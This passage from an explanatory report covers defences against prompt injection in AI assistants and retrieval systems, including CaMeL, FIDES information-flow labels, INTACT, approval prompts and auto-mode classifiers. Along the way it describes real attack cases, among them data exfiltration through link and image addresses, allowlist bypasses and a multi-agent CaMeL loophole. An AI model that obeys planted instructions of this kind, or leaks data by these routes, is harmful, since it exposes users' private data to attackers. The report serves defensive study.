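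The other checks are possible only in a search, since a single open page has no collection to restrict and no candidates to rank. Scanning a whole collection in advance is also practical. At the 37 milliseconds per text that Rai measured when the detector handled many texts at once, checking 10 million passages would take just over four days on one machine. The detector would have to work without the user's question, at the higher false positive rate.

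A false alarm also does less harm in a search, because the system can drop the suspect passage and use the next one, and the user may never notice. If an assistant flags a page the user has asked about, it has no replacement, so it has to refuse, leave out part of the page, or warn the user and ask whether to go on.

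## How can defenders limit the damage once the model has read it?

Filters miss some planted text, and models follow some of what gets through. The harm then depends on what the surrounding software lets the model do with private data, tools and links. Every measure in this section takes away something users want, but most are fixed rules in ordinary software, so more persuasive planted text doesn't weaken them.

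### Private data, strangers' text and a way out

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an assistant: access to private data, exposure to text an attacker could have written, and a way to send information out. Defenders can prevent the theft by removing any one of them. Willison, a programmer who helped coin the term "prompt injection", counts even loading an image or showing a clickable link as a way to send information out.

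Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar idea into a design rule. In one session, an agent may have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it can access private data or sensitive systems, or it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three must have supervision, such as a person approving its actions. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it also covers actions that send no data out, such as deleting a file.

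Retrieval can bring private data and a stranger's text together without the user choosing either. Suppose an employee asks the company assistant how to pay a supplier, and the search adds a confidential payment file and a stranger's email that mentions the supplier to the model's context. Someone who wants a summary of an open page can use an assistant with no access to company files. With search, the operator has to set such limits in advance, based on everything the search might return. If the collection includes email from outside, the operator should assume that any question could retrieve an attacker's text.

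Meta's rule leaves this company three options. It can exclude outside email, which also excludes the supplier's real invoices. It can remove the private files, which makes the assistant useless for this question. Or it can keep both and restrict outgoing email, either by allowing only trusted recipients or by having someone check each draft. The last option usually gives up the least, and Willison also considers the ability to send data out the easiest of the three abilities to remove.

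An agent's permissions can also change partway through a task. In Meta's example, the agent starts with internet access and no private data, then permanently loses its ability to communicate when it moves on to internal systems. Planted text from the web may still be in its context, but that text can no longer make the agent send anything out.

### Planning before reading

A stricter design prevents retrieved text from choosing the assistant's actions at all. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested it in systems where several agents work together. One of their requests was to send Julie a summary of all job applicants' details on Slack. A single CaMeL agent would handle it like this:

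1. A planning model reads the request and the descriptions of the available tools, but none of the applicants' data. It writes a short program that fetches the records, has them summarised and sends the summary to Julie.
2. Ordinary software runs the program. It stores the records under a variable name, and the planning model never sees their contents.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the records and writes the summary. An order planted in the records can distort this summary, but can't add a step to the program.
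4. Before sending anything, the software checks the action against the operator's rules, for example whether Julie may see applicants' details.

This design guarantees that planted text can't add an action the planning model didn't write into the program, but the text can still influence which of the planned actions happen. If the program books a hotel only when the hotel's page mentions a pool, whoever writes the page can decide whether the booking goes ahead.

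The guarantee can fail when agents pass work to each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave the request about applicants to three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and planted a command in the database. The coordinating agent pasted the summary into its instruction to the messaging agent. The messaging agent's planning model treated the whole instruction as its user's and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The researchers fixed this by passing outside data through a separate channel that the next planning model can't read.

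They then tested both versions on simulated office, banking, chat and travel tasks, with 949 attacked cases per model and setting. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | CaMeL with separate data channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
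| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Every attack that succeeded against the middle version used the loophole between agents. The attacks were too weak to show whether CaMeL helps GPT-5.5, since none succeeded against that model even without it. The researchers left the rules in step 4 switched off, so the results reflect only the effect of separating planning from reading.

The design makes the agents less useful. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks with no attacks, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average over the five models. The average drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The separate data channel lowered the rate by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two.

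Most failures happened because the planning model had to write the whole program before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can add a step when it finds it needs one, but a CaMeL agent can't unless the program already provides for it. In some cases, a sub-agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones, and the program continued without detecting the substitution.

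This design should work well for simple RAG, where the plan is always to search, read and answer. It works badly for a deep-research agent, which chooses each search after reading the previous results. The program could let the reading model propose searches, but planted text could then steer them.

### Labels that follow the text

Enforcing rules like the one about Julie requires knowing where each piece of data came from. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design that labels everything an agent handles. One kind of label can list who may read a text, and another can list who could have written it. CaMeL's tags similarly record a value's sources and permitted readers, according to *CaMeLoT* (2026).

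When the agent combines two texts, only people who may read both may read the result, while anyone who could have written either counts as a possible writer of it. In symbols,

readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

writers(x and y) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y)

where ∩ keeps the names on both lists and ∪ keeps the names on either. The people in this example are invented.

| | Who may read it | Who could have written it |
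|---|---|---|
| Payment file | Ana, Ben, Carla | Ana, Ben |
| Email from a stranger | Ben, Carla, Dev | The stranger |
| Answer based on both | Ben, Carla | Ana, Ben, the stranger |

The software blocks the assistant from sending the answer to Dev, because Dev isn't allowed to read the payment file. It also blocks a payment to an account number taken from the answer, because the stranger could have written that number. The rule can be too strict, though. The assistant can't send the answer to Ana either, even if she wrote half the payment file and the email contributed nothing to the answer.

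Once an agent reads a stranger's email, everything it does afterwards is labelled as influenced by the stranger, and the rules may block most of its tools. FIDES reduces this problem by hiding a text from the main model only when reading it would add a stricter label. For example, to summarise three emails and post the summary on Slack, the main model has a separate model write the summary, then passes it on by variable name without reading it. Unlike CaMeL, FIDES chooses its actions one at a time, so it can adjust to any result it is able to read.

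The separate model can also return a restricted answer, such as yes or no, to the main model. An attacker can change a no to a yes but can't put instructions in the answer, so an operator may decide to let such answers influence actions.

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated tasks, as long as the operator's rules were suitable. When FIDES and a basic agent both had to obey the rules, FIDES completed 8 percent more tasks with GPT-4o and 16 percent more with OpenAI's o1, which reasons before answering. Both models date from 2024. With the rules switched off, some attacks got through, and FIDES's extra complexity lowered task success by 6.3 percent.

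A label can only be as accurate as the system's knowledge of who wrote the text, and retrieval systems often discard that information. For the planted hotel review, the system would have to record that a guest wrote it before text extraction removes the guest's name. When a passage contains text from both the hotel and a guest, the safe choice is to label it all as the guest's.

A browser has much more information to work with. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) presents INTACT, a system for agents that operate web pages. It records which party's software created or changed each element of the page, such as a button or a paragraph. The browser's ordinary records are not enough, because on 1,270 real pages they attributed 58.7 percent of the elements from outside parties, such as advertisers, to the site itself.

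INTACT shows the model one page element at a time, so an advert's text can't affect the decision about the site's payment button. On 1,091 pages with planted attacks, 12.8 percent of the attacks got through its planning stage, compared with 73.1 percent for an ordinary planner. INTACT disrupted 3.7 percent of tasks. It doesn't cover attacks that span several pages, such as the one on Comet. A search system that stores only the extracted text can't use this method because it no longer has the page elements.

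### Asking the user

The attacks that got through INTACT's planning stage could only prompt the user for consent, and Meta's rule also relies on human approval when an agent needs all three properties. Human approval protects users only if they can recognise a bad request.

A user with a page open can check it before approving an action. When the action comes from a retrieved passage, an approval prompt such as "Pay £4,200 to account 3319?" gives the user nothing to check it against. A useful prompt would show the full action, mark which details came from outside, and include the passage that supplied them, with its author and date. For this payment, it might add that the account number comes from an email sent by someone outside the company and differs from the number in the payment file. The software should take these facts from its own labels, because planted text could influence an explanation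 written by the model.

Few people would read a permission prompt fifty times a day. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this rate doesn't prove carelessness. Better evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which Anthropic replaced one prompt per session with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of testers refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

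The testers were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. A programmer could also recognise the danger from the text of the command. A payment to the wrong account looks like any other payment, so users might miss it even more often.

Anthropic's response is to have Claude ask for permission less often. In *auto mode*, a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. A separate check screens web pages, files and tool results, and warns the model about anything that looks like an injection. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend this to most Claude apps, although the published tests cover only Claude Code. Claude now works nine times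 longer between interruptions, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*.

The classifier blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands from the experiment. In a separate test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. This is weak evidence that auto mode helps, because the success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09 percent even with the permission checks switched off. The attacks had also been developed against an older Claude model, so attacks aimed at the newer ones might succeed more often.

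The evidence for checking actions automatically is clearer with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the same test. The model's rate fell from 19.03 percent with full access to 5.83 percent with OpenAI's own automatic review on.

In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* on his blog, Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constant permission prompts, but wants more independent confirmation. He doubts that any classifier could catch an attack in which a software package contains instructions for the agent to run a second, malicious package as a normal part of testing. Auto mode also offers no fixed guarantee, unlike a rule that blocks every payment to an account number that came from an outsider's text.

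### Links, images and other outgoing requests

EchoLeak and the Slack AI attack needed no tool for sending messages, because they put the stolen data in the address of an image or link in the assistant's answer. In their basic design, Costa and colleagues treat answers to the user as harmless and check only tool calls, though they note that a system can check answers too. An assistant that displays images or links needs that check.

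A simple rule is to let the assistant visit only addresses it didn't make up. Willison says Claude's web fetch tool could open only addresses that the user had typed or that its search tool had returned. An injected instruction to add the user's name to the end of an address and visit it would therefore fail.

In July 2026, however, Ayush Paul found that the tool could also follow links on pages it had already fetched. He built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and told the assistant to spell out the user's name by clicking through them. The sequence of visits revealed the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following such links.

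Other products keep a list of approved sites, and attackers have found ways round several of them:

- Salesforce's list included a site whose registration had expired. Researchers registered it themselves and received customer data there. Salesforce then corrected the list and stopped its agent from writing links to untrusted sites.
- Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general-purpose agent, could contact Anthropic's own servers. An attacker could have it upload the user's files there, into the attacker's account.
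- Google's coding tool Antigravity allowed a site where anyone can create a page that records incoming requests.
- Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email the user's own inbox without approval. When the user opened the message, its images could send data to an attacker.

In each case, the rule considered where the data was going but missed who could read it there.

A web search can also leak data because the query goes to an outside server. In an attack on Notion's agent, a PDF contained hidden instructions to "search" for a web address that included a list of clients, and the search tool accepted complete web addresses. Notion could have prevented this by limiting the tool to ordinary search terms. If an assistant included company secrets in those terms, they would still reach the search provider, though not the attacker directly.

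OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes an optional setting that closes many of these routes. When it is on, ChatGPT reads only stored copies of web pages, so an attacker's server doesn't receive a request. ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary answers, and it can't download files, use agent mode or do deep research. Search results may be missing or out of date. OpenAI recommends the setting for people who handle sensitive data and says most others don't need it.

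Lockdown Mode doesn't change network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In company-managed workspaces, it doesn't automatically turn off every connected app, so administrators have to choose which ones to allow. OpenAI rates searching an indexed copy of company data as medium risk. Such searches can avoid live requests to outside services, but they still give the assistant access to sensitive information.

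Restrictions on outgoing requests work equally well whether planted text comes from an open page or a retrieved passage, because they apply after the model has read it. They also don't depend on the user noticing anything, so they are especially useful when no page is on the screen.

### An answer that is merely slanted

These measures limit the actions an injection can trigger, but an injection can slant an answer without triggering any. Suppose a traveller asks a CaMeL-style assistant for the quietest hotel. The plan is to search the reviews, have the reading model choose a hotel, and then display its name. If a planted review leads the reading model to choose the wrong hotel, the traveller gets bad advice even though every step follows the plan and no private data leaks.

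Labels help only if the slanted value is later used in an action. They can stop the assistant from booking the hotel based on a guest's review, but blocking every answer that draws on guest reviews would make the assistant useless for judging noise. The assistant could tell the traveller that its choice relies on reviews by strangers, but that is also true of honest recommendations.

Developers acknowledge this limit. OpenAI says that text planted in a stored web page or an uploaded file can still make an answer wrong in Lockdown Mode. Meta lists misinformation in answers among the lower-consequence effects that its rule doesn't address. That ranking makes sense for answers about hotels, but a false answer about a medicine could do more harm than a leaked email.

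### Finding the passage responsible

When someone does notice a slanted answer, the operator needs to know what the model read. With an open page, there is only one source to check, but a search system may have read six passages and a research agent hundreds.

The most useful thing to log is the exact text of each passage as the model received it, because the live page may have changed. The log should also include the passage's source and author, the passage's rank before and after reranking, and the date of the stored copy. It should record the user's question, any rewritten version of it, the model version and the resulting actions. For an agent, the log should also preserve the order of events, because one planted passage may have led the agent to the next.

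Logging the passages retrieved for each answer takes little storage. Six passages of 1,000 characters take up about 6 kilobytes, so 200,000 answers need about 1.2 gigabytes. Privacy is a bigger concern, since the log becomes another copy of confidential files and emails. OpenAI lets eligible Enterprise and Edu administrators review records of supported app activity, subject to their settings and permissions.

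A log narrows the search to a list of passages. Labels often can't narrow it further, because FIDES normally treats an answer as influenced by everything the model read. Costa and colleagues mention a method by Siddiqui and others that identifies which inputs actually influenced an answer and regenerates the answer from those alone. They report that the new answers are about as useful as the originals.

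An operator with a complete log can also remove one passage at a time and rerun the question to find which passage contains a planted order. Suppose the model follows the order in 40 percent of runs with all six passages present. If the operator removes a harmless passage, the chance that the model ignores the order in ten runs in a row is 0.6^10, or about 0.6 percent. Ten such runs are therefore strong evidence that the removed passage contained the order. Testing all six passages this way takes 60 runs.

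If the model follows the order in only 2 percent of runs, the operator needs about 150 runs per passage to get the chance of such a false lead below 5 percent, or about 900 for all six. The method also fails if two passages contain the same order, because removing either one leaves the other in place. The operator would then have to remove passages in pairs.

Injected text that slants an answer is harder to identify than an obvious order, because removing an honest passage can also change a recommendation. If the assistant stops recommending a hotel when one review is removed, that review made the difference, but the operator still has to find out whether an attacker or a real guest wrote it.
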